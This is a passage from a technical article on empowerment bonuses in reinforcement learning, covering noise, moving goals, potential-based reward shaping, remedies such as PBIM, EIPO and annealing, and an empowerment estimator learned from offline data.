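$$u = \frac{\tanh\!\big(x/(\nu\tau)\big) - x}{\tau}.$$

Near the middle, $\tanh(z)$ is close to $z$, so the direction depends on whether $\nu\tau$ is above or below 1. The point steers back to the middle while more than $1/\nu$ units of time remain, and then towards one of the targets. This switch happens two units before the end with $\nu = 0.5$ and ten units before the end with $\nu = 0.1$. More noise therefore delays the choice, even though the formula contains no bonus for keeping options open.

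An agent that maximises expected task reward already accounts for the risk of slipping, so noise alone is not a reason to add empowerment. In the grid with two goals, the noisy route was better even allowing for slips, so avoiding it lowered the expected return. An empowerment bonus is more useful when losing control could cause damage that the task reward leaves out, such as a robot falling onto something fragile.

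### A goal that moves

Catenacci Volpi and Polani's main argument for waiting is that goals change. They tested it in an 18 × 18 grid where the shortest route to the goal again led through a tunnel. With μ = 0.03 and a three-step horizon, the GDE agent took a longer route around the tunnel. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random cell. Neither agent had information about when or where the goal would move, and each then followed a new policy of the same kind to the new goal.

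Over 10,000 simulations, the GDE agent did no worse than the optimal one and perhaps slightly better. This is a good result for such a low goal weight, especially since the agent in the other tunnel grid stopped short of its goal at μ = 0.03.

The average return covers only the steps after the goal moved, and the goal moved in every trial. Before the move, both agents lose 1 point of reward per step whichever route they take. The longer route gives a lower total reward only when the goal stays where it is, and the experiment has no such trials.

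If the detour costs $k$ extra steps when the goal stays and saves $m$ steps when it moves, it pays off only if the probability of a move is greater than

$$\frac{k}{k+m}.$$

For example, a four-step detour that saves one step afterwards is worthwhile only if the goal moves more than 80% of the time. The measured saving was close to zero, so on this grid the longer route would be worthwhile only if the goal was almost certain to move.

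The same reasoning applies to standing still. Suppose an agent is in the middle of a corridor of nine cells and its goal is at one end. If the goal moves to a random cell, the agent is on average 2.22 steps away from it. If the agent had first taken one step towards the old goal, the average would be 2.33. Waiting therefore saves 0.11 steps on average if the goal moves and adds one step if it does not, so it shortens the expected path only if the probability of a move during that step is above 90%.

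Waiting is more attractive when a step is hard to undo. If the next step takes the agent through a door that closes behind it, and returning takes ten extra steps, the agent should wait when the probability that the goal will move is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In general, the threshold is $1/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the number of extra steps the agent will need if the goal moves after the agent has gone ahead.

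Empowerment is only a rough measure of whether a move permanently limits the agent's options. Over a short horizon, a dead end that takes one step to leave and a room whose door will never open again both score low, although the agent can safely enter the dead end. A longer horizon separates them better because the agent has time to leave the dead end and reach other cells.

### Variety against an opponent

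An opponent gives an agent a different reason to keep several options, because a player who always makes the same shot is easy to beat. Gabriel, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *Empowered skills*, used this argument to train a simulated robot arm to play table tennis with varied strokes. Their algorithm maximises

$$J(\pi) + \beta H_O(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $H_O$ is the entropy of the outcomes of the strokes. The designer decides what counts as an outcome, such as where the ball lands. In a simulator without noise, outcome entropy equals the mutual information between the movement the robot chooses and its outcome, so the bonus is effective empowerment over that outcome. With noise, it would also reward variation that the robot does not control.

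The algorithm builds on relative entropy policy search (REPS), which learns a distribution over movement parameters and limits how much that distribution changes in each update. Gabriel and colleagues added the outcome term and trained the algorithm with and without it for 100 updates of 50 strokes each, with five runs per setting. The reward was higher when the ball landed closer to a target on the opponent's side.

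| Method | Average reward | Outcome entropy |
|---|---|---|
| REPS | 18.1 | −8.1 |
| Empowered Skills, β = 10 | 17.7 | −3.7 |
| Empowered Skills, β = 100 | 17.4 | −2.9 |
| Empowered Skills, β = 1000 | 10.5 | −1.7 |

The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so only differences in entropy matter. The entropy rises by 5.2 nats from REPS to β = 100, which corresponds to a landing area about 185 times as large, while the reward falls by 4%. At β = 1000, the reward falls by 42% because some balls go into the net.

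The centre of the landing area also moved from the target towards the middle of the table as β grew. Gabriel and colleagues estimate that about half the shots would have missed the table if the same spread had stayed centred on the target. The robot therefore gave up some accuracy so that it could vary its shots and still hit the table.

At β = 100, one nat of variety counts for more than five times the average reward, so the best policy for this objective should earn far less reward than the trained policy did. The algorithm probably stopped far from that best policy, perhaps because each update fits a single Gaussian to a small sample. The weights in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much variety a reward of a given size can support.

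A reaching task with a five-joint arm gave a similar result. The outcome was the final position of the middle joint. Larger values of β spread it over a wider area, and the drop in reward was much smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment also tested MORE, an algorithm that slows the loss of randomness in the policy. Its final movement parameters were far more random than those of the other methods, but its outcomes were less varied than those of Empowered Skills at any setting. Different movement parameters can produce similar outcomes, as redundant actions do in the four-room grid.

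The choice of outcome again affects what the robot varies. When Gabriel and colleagues used the ball's speed on impact as the outcome instead of its landing position, the robot varied the ball's speed more, but the balls landed in a much smaller area.

The robot has no incentive to wait, because it earns the bonus by completing strokes. When the bonus conflicts with the task, the robot misses shots instead of leaving episodes unfinished. This design is much safer than a bonus for every step spent in an open position, but it works only for tasks the agent repeats many times.

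Gabriel and colleagues did not test the robot against an opponent, so the advantage of being unpredictable is plausible but not demonstrated. Their reward measures only distance to a target, and the outcome term stands in for the missing opponent. If the reward came from winning points against an adaptive opponent, varied strokes would earn more even without the outcome term, and the right amount of variety would depend on how well the opponent anticipates them.

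They suggested that a higher-level policy could later choose among varied skills to suit the opponent. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes a robot with this structure, in which a high-level controller selects among 17 low-level controllers, four for returning serves and 13 for rallies. Its designers wanted varied playing styles so that the high-level controller would have options. They got part of that variety without a bonus, because their training method could produce different behaviour from the same objective.

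Delay makes sense when the goal is likely to change before the agent arrives and its next move would be hard to undo, or when noise could harm something that the task reward leaves out. Against an opponent, it usually makes more sense for the agent to vary its actions than to delay them. But a bonus with a constant weight is the same for an open cell whether the chance of a new goal is 1% or 90%, so the designer has to decide when delay makes sense and set β or μ accordingly.

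## Adding empowerment without changing the best policy

If the agent gets a bonus for every step it spends in an open position, it never finishes once the bonus weight β is above a break-even point. Designers can avoid having to find that point by using a different kind of bonus. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for changes in some function of the state instead of for the function's value. With empowerment as that function, the agent gains reward by moving to a state with more control and loses it by moving back. The best policy for the task then stays the same at every β.

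### Rewarding changes in empowerment

The function is called a *potential* and written Φ. The agent learns from

$$r + \beta\big(\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big).$$

Potential empowerment is the right choice for Φ because it depends only on the state, while effective empowerment also depends on the agent's policy. The proof below does not cover a Φ that changes with the policy. The name "potential-based shaping" is unrelated to *potential empowerment*.

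On the dry floor at γ = 0.99, an agent receives a reward of 0.90β for stepping from a dead end (0.69 nats) into an open cell (1.61 nats) and −0.92β for stepping back. The agent therefore loses a little reward by going back and forth, whereas a plain bonus would reward it at every step.

The proof adds up the extra reward along a path of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

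Each state in the middle of the path appears twice. The agent gains $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves, so the two cancel. The final term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, is zero if the episode ends, because the designer sets Φ to zero there, and shrinks to zero with $\gamma^T$ if the episode never ends. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains.

The agent cannot change where it started, so shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same $\beta\Phi(s_0)$, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The same argument from any later state gives

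$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta\Phi(s),$$

where $Q$ and $Q'$ are the action values without and with shaping. The subtracted term is the same for all actions, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, notes that the identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

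*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of change, except rescaling the reward, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes more about the environment. For example, Klassen quotes an experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards a goal but lost nothing for driving away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

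### Finishing beats waiting at any weight

Suppose an agent is in an open cell next to a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The table compares three plans at β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

| Plan | Return, plain bonus | Return, shaped bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Wait one step, then finish | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| Wait for ever | 16.1 | −0.16 |

With the plain bonus, waiting is worth more than finishing because β is far above the break-even weight of 0.0062. With shaping, finishing now is worth exactly $R$ (the goal reward) more than waiting forever and $(1-\gamma)R$ more than waiting one step, regardless of β.

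At β = 1, the agent receives 1 − 1.61 = −0.61 when it finishes. Finishing is still better than waiting, because the agent loses 0.016 at every step it waits, and those losses add up to 1.61.

### What the guarantee costs

A bonus that cannot change the best policy can only affect how the agent gets there. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent with shaping behaves like one that has no shaping but starts with $\beta\Phi(s)$ added to its initial values. Q-learning moves each action value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, by an error of

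$$\delta = r + \beta\gamma\Phi(s') - \beta\Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

If an agent's values start out higher by $\beta\Phi$, the two Φ terms are already inside $Q(s',a')$ and $Q(s,a)$, so the error is identical. If both agents have the same experience, their values always differ by $\beta\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action. Both agents therefore have the same action probabilities under any rule that depends only on differences between action values, as most common exploration rules do.

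Empowerment then works as an initial guess that states with more control are worth more. With a learning rate of 0.1, only 12% of an initial value remains after twenty updates, not counting what updates carry back from the values of later states. Because the guess raises the values of all actions in a state equally, it doesn't affect the agent's choice there until the agent has moved and updated its values.

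The best choice for Φ is the task's optimal value function. Klassen points out that this choice makes every optimal value zero in the shaped problem, which makes learning easy. Empowerment resembles that function only where states with more control are closer to the goal. This tended to be true on average in the maze of Klyubin and colleagues, so empowerment is a reasonable choice when the goal could be anywhere. It is a poor choice when the goal is at the bottom of a dead end, because it makes the agent less inclined to enter until it has found the goal by some other means.

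Shaping may also help by making initial values too high, an effect unrelated to control. Wiewiora notes that when initial values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find a goal, while in a deterministic world, values that are too high reduce this to polynomial time. With a single reward of 1, no state is worth more than 1, and on the dry floor any β above 1.44 puts every initial value above 1, even in a dead end. A constant potential would make the agent just as optimistic, so a test of empowerment shaping should include one as a baseline.

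### When the sum no longer cancels

If Φ is not zero when an episode ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to end. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, credit Grześ (2017) with both this observation and the remedy of setting the potential to zero at the last step.

This mistake is easy to make with empowerment, because a program may compute Φ for whichever cell the agent occupies at the end. Suppose two equally distant goals give rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the better one is in a dead end while the other is on open floor. If the final Φ still includes the goal cell's empowerment, any β above 0.11 makes the agent choose the worse goal.

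A time limit can also bring back the waiting problem. If time runs out in an open cell and its potential still counts, an agent next to a goal with $k$ steps left prefers to let the time run out when $\beta\gamma^k \times 1.61$ exceeds the goal reward. With one step left and a reward of 1, this happens above β = 0.63, which is a hundred times the plain bonus's break-even weight. The potential can still count if the time limit exists only for training and the algorithm follows Pardo and colleagues' advice for such limits.

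The sum also fails to cancel if the estimate of Φ changes between the agent's arrival in a state and its departure. If the network rates a cell at 1.6 nats on arrival and 1.2 on departure, the agent keeps 0.4β for nothing. If the estimate rises instead, the agent loses reward. According to Forbes and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that a potential may vary over time as long as the shaping term is

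$$\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t),$$

so that the value credited on arrival is the one charged on departure.

Updating the empowerment network only between episodes is usually simpler. The agent's value estimates will still be off by the change in Φ, so it will have to adjust them. An algorithm with a replay buffer should also recompute the shaping term for each stored transition, because old and new potentials don't cancel.

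### An empowerment potential learned from demonstrations

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used an empowerment potential without a given task reward. Their agent infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The demonstrations don't determine a unique reward, because adding a shaping term to a reward leaves the expert's behaviour optimal. If the inferred reward includes the wrong shaping term, it may fail in a new environment.

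Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method they extend, trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the agent's. The classifier scores a transition by

$$f(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where the network learns both the reward $r$ and the potential $h$. In its standard form, $r$ depends only on the state. Qureshi and colleagues let $r$ depend on the action too and replaced $h$ with a one-step empowerment estimate Φ. They learn Φ alongside the policy π and an inverse dynamics model $q$ by reducing the gap

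$$\ell = \big|\log q(a\mid s,s') - \log\pi(a\mid s) - \Phi(s)\big|.$$

The policy receives $f - \log\pi$ minus a multiple of $\ell$.

They tested whether the inferred reward still worked after the environment changed. In one test, the reward was inferred from an ordinary four-legged robot, and a new policy had to use it to make a robot with two disabled legs run forward. In the other, a wall in a small maze moved, so the agent had to take the opposite route to the goal. The table gives the average scores and standard deviations over five runs.

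| Method | Maze | Robot with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trained on the true reward | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.66 ± 14.38 |
| AIRL, reward from state only | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| AIRL, reward from state and action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |
| Empowerment potential, reward from state and action | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.43 ± 43.17 |

The empowerment version reached 81% of the expert's score on the damaged robot, compared with 41% for the better AIRL variant. In the maze, it closed only about a third of the gap between that variant and the expert, so the claim of "near-optimal" rewards fits the robot results better than the maze results.

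When the environment stayed the same, the empowerment version gave no advantage. On the intact four-legged robot, it scored 641, compared with 646 for AIRL with the same kind of reward and 739 for GAIL, which imitates the expert without recovering a reward.

The transfer gains are large, but they are not evidence for shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, because the method departs from the theory in two ways. It takes Φ(s') from an older copy of the network and Φ(s) from the current one, which leaves a remainder at every step until the copies match again. It also adds the penalty $\ell$ to the reward, and this penalty is not potential-based. Qureshi and colleagues show in their appendix that $\ell$ cancels −Φ(s), so the policy receives γΦ(s') as a plain bonus. Their derivation assumes that the expression inside the absolute value is positive, but if Φ fits well, it should be negative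 about as often as positive.

The penalty had a weight of 1 in the transfer tests and 0.001 in the imitation tests. The large gains came with the higher weight, and no experiment separates the penalty's effect from the potential's.

### Remedies for bonuses that are not potentials

Most bonuses are not fixed functions of the state, so ordinary shaping cannot use them as they are. Researchers have developed four general ways to limit how much a bonus changes the best policy, mostly while working with bonuses other than empowerment.

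| Remedy | Signals in the experiments | Tried with empowerment? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bonus back at the end of the episode | Visit counts, novelty | No |
| Require the best possible task return | Novelty, and curiosity in a preliminary test | No |
| Use a potential over everything the agent has experienced | Levers tried, first winning lever, furthest distance reached | No |
| Anneal the bonus weight to zero | Novelty | Yes, in 2026 |

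#### Taking the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues call their method potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonus $F_n$ as usual until the last of the episode's $N$ steps, when it receives

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n.$$

The powers of γ cancel the discounting, so the bonuses and the penalties that follow them add up to zero on every path. The penalties come later so that an agent can use the bonuses as hints until it discovers the penalties.

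The deduction at the end of an episode can discourage an agent from finishing. If the empowerment bonus is 0.16 per step and the agent waits 99 steps before finishing, 27 is deducted to cancel the earlier bonuses just as it earns a reward of 1. Until its value estimates account for this properly, the agent may avoid the goal. Forbes and colleagues anticipated that agents would learn to treat the ends of episodes as bad, and built a normalised version of the method that first subtracts the average bonus.

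They tested both versions in DoorKey with a bonus that shrinks each time the agent revisits a position. The table shows how many training steps the policy took to settle, with the average episode length afterwards in brackets.

| β | γ | Plain bonus | Normalised PBIM | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 1.46 million (37.3) | 1.67 million (36.4) | 2.95 million (35.9) |
| 0.02 | 0.995 | 2.88 million (60.5) | 1.67 million (51.8) | Never settled |
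| 0.025 | 0.995 | 6.07 million (62.0) | 1.26 million (51.2) | Never settled |

PBIM helped most where the plain bonus changed the best policy most often. PBIM was slightly slower than the plain bonus at the smallest weight, and the unnormalised version never settled at the two larger weights. The reported spread is across 16 parallel processes rather than separate training runs, so the exact ratios may not repeat.

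One experiment on a small cliff-walking grid used random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for observations on which a predictor network still makes large errors. The agent with plain RND never reached the goal, while the agent with normalised PBIM matched one without a bonus over ten runs.

The proof assumes that a bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions, and Forbes and colleagues name empowerment as the main exception. A longer paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), generalises the method so that bonuses can be cancelled earlier, but still excludes most empowerment bonuses. This exclusion seems too broad, because the value of potential empowerment is fixed once the agent reaches a state, whatever it does next. The objection does apply to estimates computed from the agent's next several actions.

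#### Requiring the best task return

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, maximise task reward plus bonus under the condition that the policy earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Since nobody knows that amount in advance, their method, EIPO, also trains a policy on task reward only and uses it as the standard. The mixed policy learns from

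$$(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{bonus}},$$

and α rises when this policy earns less task reward than the other one.

With an empowerment bonus of 0.16 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent next to a goal worth 1 would need α to rise above about 15 before it preferred finishing to waiting. If neither policy has found the goal, both get no task reward and α does not rise, so the bonus keeps its influence while the agent still needs it. EIPO assumes that the two policies stay similar, because each learns partly from the other's experience.

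Chen and colleagues compared methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs each, by the probability that one method outscores another. PPO with an RND bonus beat PPO without a bonus 49% of the time, while EIPO with the same bonus beat it 65% of the time. On the games where RND had already helped, EIPO averaged 436 and RND averaged 385, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. EIPO helped mostly by keeping the bonus from lowering scores on games that did not need one. Results with a curiosity bonus were less consistent.

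#### Potentials over the agent's experience

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) let the potential depend on everything the agent has seen during training, not just its current state. They prove that if such a potential is bounded and never falls, any policy that is best for the shaped reward eventually becomes nearly optimal for the task. Within an episode, the shaping terms cancel except for the potential at the last step. Because the potential is bounded and never falls, it must eventually almost stop rising, so the agent then has almost nothing to gain by influencing it.

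Their Mountain Car experiment involves a choice similar to the one between finishing and waiting. A car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach a flag, and it gets a reward of -1 per step until it does. When PPO also received a reward for the car's distance from the lowest point, it explored further at first but then learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the extra reward. Ordinary potential-based shaping, with the same distance as the potential, preserved the best policy but did not speed up learning. Using the furthest distance reached so far as the potential, smoothed over time, got the car to the flag sooner and kept the best policy.

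For empowerment, the potential could be the highest empowerment reached so far, which is bounded and never falls. On the dry floor, this would be useless after the agent reaches its first open cell, since no cell has higher empowerment. For curiosity, Lidayan and colleagues propose combining a potential of this kind with an ordinary state potential from a model that can change between episodes but not within one. The same combination would suit empowerment, but they did not test it.

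They criticise PBIM because information gathered in an episode keeps its value after the episode ends, so the agent should not lose the reward for gathering it. This criticism applies less to empowerment, because an agent's control over its surroundings ends with the episode.

#### Annealing

The simplest remedy is to reduce β to zero during training, so that the agent eventually learns from task reward alone. Forbes and colleagues describe a method from Behboudian and colleagues (2022) that does this, and they note that it leaves the agent without guidance for part of its training. The agent also needs enough training left to unlearn what it learned from the bonus.

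The schedule for β matters a great deal when an agent can wait. Suppose β starts at 0.1 and the break-even weight is 0.0062. If β decreases linearly to zero over a million steps, waiting is better for the agent during the first 938,000. If β instead halves every 100,000 steps, it falls below the break-even weight after about 400,000, although it never reaches zero.

A fixed schedule also cannot respond to the agent's progress. In Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, an annealed RND bonus did better than a constant one, but EIPO beat the annealed version 59% of the time. In most games EIPO shifted weight towards the task during training, but in *Carnival* it shifted weight back to the bonus near the end, and the score jumped. The main test of annealing with empowerment uses a 2026 bonus learned from recorded data.

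## An empowerment bonus learned from recorded data

An agent usually has to act in an environment before it can estimate how much control each state offers. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (October 2026) estimates this from recorded data instead. Garg, Myers and colleagues train an estimator on unlabelled trajectories from an unknown policy, freeze it, and use its estimates as a bonus for a new agent that gets a sparse reward for reaching goals. They also change the bonus so that the agent should lose nothing by leaving a state that offers a lot of control, and they anneal the bonus's weight to zero.

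### Estimating control without acting

The estimator has 50 skills, and a state has high empowerment if the skills lead from it to clearly different futures. The recordings contain no skills, only transitions from a state and an action to a next state. The method therefore has to predict the outcomes of policies that nobody has ever run.

It does this by learning a *discounted occupancy* for each skill, which is a distribution over the states that the skill will visit, with nearer states counting more. For skill $z$ started in state $s$, it is

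$$\rho_z(s^+\mid s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^{k-1}\,P(s_{t+k}=s^+\mid s_t=s,\,z).$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, half of the weight falls on the next 69 steps. The occupancy obeys a recursion much like Bellman's equation. If the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the skill afterwards, then

$$\rho_z(s^+\mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{1}[s'=s^+] + \gamma\,\rho_z(s^+\mid s')\Big].$$

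The recording supplies $a$ and $s'$, and the current skill policy determines what happens from $s'$ onwards. Data recorded under one policy can therefore be used to learn what would happen under another.

Estimated empowerment is the mutual information between the skill and the future state when the agent picks a skill at random:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{z}\mathbb{E}_{s^+\sim\rho_z}\left[\log\frac{\rho_z(s^+\mid s)}{\frac{1}{50}\sum_{z'}\rho_{z'}(s^+\mid s)}\right].$$

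If all 50 skills have the same future, this is zero. If they split evenly into five groups with separate futures, it is $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats, the same as for an open cell on the dry floor. It cannot exceed $\ln 50 = 3.91$ nats.

The skill policy learns at the same time as the occupancies, and its training favours actions that make the skills' futures easier to tell apart. The occupancy model represents each skill's futures as a Gaussian in a learned 256-dimensional space, so how distinguishable the skills are depends on the distance between the centres. With only two skills, centres two standard deviations apart would give 0.34 nats and centres four apart would give 0.63, out of a possible 0.69.

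In theory, the estimate is a lower bound on potential empowerment, since another set of skills might do better. In practice, errors in the learned occupancies can raise or lower it. Using a fixed number of skills avoids a problem in Leibfried and colleagues' robot experiments, where the bonus grew with the precision of the inverse dynamics model. When Garg and colleagues varied the noise on the skills' actions from 0.0001 to 0.1, the estimate barely changed.

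The main danger in learning from recordings is that a skill may choose actions missing from them, for which the occupancy model's estimates are unreliable. A penalty therefore pulls every skill towards the recorded behaviour, but if it is too strong, the skills can no longer differ. In one set of recordings, a four-legged robot (an "ant") near a ball almost always dribbled it. With a penalty ten times the usual one, all the skills dribbled too, and estimated empowerment was low where the ball was. Good estimates require a penalty within a range of about one order of magnitude.

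### What the estimates look like

With the usual penalty, the estimate is highest around the ball, where the ant can approach, dribble or walk away. In a maze, it is highest at two corridor junctions and lower in corners and dead ends. In a maze with teleporters, it drops sharply at each teleporter entrance because the exit is random.

The peak appears around the ball even though nothing in this method marks the ball as special, whereas Dai and colleagues and Rasheed and colleagues had to tell their agents which object mattered. But the recordings show an ant playing with a ball, so some knowledge of what matters may have entered through the choice of data.

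True empowerment values are intractable in continuous environments, so Garg and colleagues compared these maps with those from four older estimators adapted to recorded data. None gave a comparable map. Three of the four measure the information between a single recorded action and the future, under whatever policy made the recordings. This quantity is closer to the effective empowerment of the recorded policy than to potential empowerment, so their maps could differ from the new ones without being wrong. The fourth does use skills, but its estimate was at its upper limit almost everywhere. A grid world with known empowerment values would have been a more useful check.

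The estimates along recorded trajectories show a problem for any bonus on the current state, because empowerment can fall partway through a task. When a robot arm moves a cube, empowerment rises as the gripper approaches and grasps the cube, falls while the arm carries it, and rises again as the arm lowers and releases it. Garg and colleagues explain that the gripper has to stay closed to keep control of the cube, which leaves the arm fewer choices. When the ant kicks the ball, empowerment drops sharply and stays low until the ant catches up.

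Part of the fall in estimated empowerment during the lift could come from the data. An arm that holds a cube in a recording probably carries it somewhere and puts it down, much as the ant near the ball nearly always dribbled, and the penalty would pull all the skills towards that one behaviour. Either way, the bonus uses the estimate, so it falls during a lift that the task may require. If a lift lowered the estimate by 1 nat for 20 steps, a plain bonus would reduce the agent's return by about 18β at $\gamma = 0.99$.

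### Predicting the best point of a trajectory

Garg and colleagues want the agent to visit states with high empowerment more often and explore from there, without the penalty for moving on that comes with a plain bonus. So they train a network $B(s,a)$ to predict the *highest* empowerment anywhere on the trajectory that contains the transition:

$$\min_B\;\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(B(s_t,a_t) - \max_{0\le k\le T}\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s_k)\Big)^2\right].$$

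The maximum includes past steps as well as future ones. If a trajectory passes through a junction and ends in a dead end, every transition gets the junction's value, including the last step into the dead end. Similarly, the arm that lifts a cube keeps the value it reached at the grasp.

The agent does not collect $B$ as a reward. Its policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(s,a,g) + \beta B(s,a) - \alpha_{\text{ent}}\log\pi(a\mid s,g)\big],$$

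where $g$ is the goal, $\alpha_{\text{ent}}$ is the weight on randomness and $f$ is a learned critic. The bonus enters once per decision, so the agent has no growing sum of bonuses to collect by standing still, and the break-even formula for a plain bonus does not apply.

The critic is also unusual, because no designer wrote a reward for it to learn from. It comes from *contrastive reinforcement learning* (CRL), which Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The critic compares an encoding of the state and action with an encoding of the goal. It learns to tell states that really came later on the same trajectory from states that did not. Its output then acts as a value function for reaching the goal, and in the ideal case it equals

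$$f(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

up to a constant, where $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the discounted probability of being at $g$ later.

The critic and the bonus are therefore both measured in nats, unlike most of the pairs in earlier experiments, so the bonus weight β gives the number of nats in the critic that offset one nat of bonus. At β = 10, a difference of 0.1 nats in $B$ between two actions counts as much as a factor of $e^1 \approx 2.7$ in the probability of reaching the goal. A delay of 100 steps lowers the critic by about the same amount, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

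The two terms are also related in theory. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi et al., 2021) shows that ordinary goal-conditioned learning is a special case of maximising a bound on empowerment. In this case, each goal is a skill, and the classifier guesses the goal with a Gaussian centred on the state the agent reached. The skill reward, the logarithm of the probability of a correct guess, is then minus the squared distance to the goal, apart from constants. Learning to reach every goal and learning distinguishable skills are thus nearly the same problem. The bonus adds a preference for places from which the agent can reach many of those goals.

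### Does the pull go away?

Using the trajectory maximum removes the incentive to stay at the highest point of the map. Every trajectory through the best junction has that junction's value as its maximum, so $B$ is the same whether the agent stays or leaves, and the choice depends only on the critic.

Elsewhere, the bonus can still draw the agent away from the goal, because $B$ depends only on the current state and action, not on where the agent has been. Suppose the best junction has an estimate of 3 nats and the region at the far end of a corridor never exceeds 2. An agent has passed the junction and is halfway down the corridor, heading for a goal in the far region. Every stored trajectory that steps back towards the junction from here reaches it, so $B$ is 3 for stepping back. If half of the trajectories that step onwards came from the junction, and the other half started in the far region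 and never visited the junction, $B$ is 2.5 for stepping onwards.

The agent has already earned the 3 nats and would gain nothing by going back, but $B$ is still half a nat higher for going back. At β = 10 that difference becomes 5 nats, so the critic outweighs it only if stepping back makes the goal about 150 times less likely. The agent could turn round at the same place every time it came down the corridor. If all the stored trajectories had come through the junction, $B$ would be 3 in both directions and the problem would not arise.

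The experiments lie between these two extremes. The new agent always starts in the same place, so its own trajectories to distant parts of a maze will mostly have passed the same junctions. The recordings are more mixed. Some consist of short segments, many of which never reach a junction. For those segments, the "trajectory maximum" covers only the immediate surroundings, so it is closer to a plain bonus.

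*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) studies agents that maximise the highest reward on a trajectory instead of the sum, and shows that the best action then depends on the highest reward so far. In its example, an agent earns 6 on the first step and then chooses between a risky gamble that gives 12 or 0 with equal probability and a safer one that gives 9 or 7. Counting the 6, the expected maximum is 9 for the risky gamble and 8 for the safer one. Without the 6, the risky gamble's expected maximum falls to 6 while the safer one's stays at 8, so the safer one is better.

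They therefore give the policy an extra input, the discounted highest reward so far. An agent with this memory has no incentive to stay at a local peak, since any path away from it is at least as good. In mazes where cells on the way to the goal also gave a reward, standard algorithms tended to settle in those cells as the rewards became sparser, while the versions with the memory learned to reach the goal at every spacing. This result does not fully carry over to empowerment, because the goal in those mazes had the highest reward, whereas a goal often has low empowerment. Still, giving $B$ the highest empowerment so far as an input would fix the corridor example and is easy to try.

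Another weakness of the maximum is that one overestimated state raises the target for the whole trajectory. The estimator is frozen, so experience never corrects the error, and a new agent may reach states that the recordings never covered. Garg and colleagues train two copies of $B$ and use the lower prediction, but both copies learn from the same targets, so this does not correct the estimator's errors.

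Annealing limits all of these problems by reducing the bonus weight β linearly to zero over the first half of training. In the corridor, if stepping back lowers the critic's output by 1 nat, the bonus outweighs that loss while β is above 2. β falls below 2 after 40% of training if it starts at 10, and after about 47% if it starts at 30. The critic then determines the agent's choice, though it may take a while to recover because it also learns from stored trajectories in which the agent turned back.

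Garg and colleagues report, without giving figures, that annealing the bonus weight worked better than keeping it constant. This is weak evidence that some of the pull remains, since annealing should matter less if the trajectory maximum removed the pull entirely. The evidence is weak because any bonus can add noise late in training, and they annealed a baseline's novelty bonus for the same reason. Their objection to a plain empowerment bonus is sound, but they did not test one, so no experiment measures how much the trajectory maximum improves on it.

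Others have proposed different ways to stop an agent from settling. In *Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (2021), Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues reward the agent for *improving* its empowerment estimate, which should give it less reason to stay once it has learned what a place offers. That would not work with a frozen estimator, which never improves. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* suggests changing the environment so that the agent's actions become less reliable as its energy runs down. Its empowerment then falls wherever it stands, and it has to leave to recharge. This proposal has no results so far.

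### Nine tests

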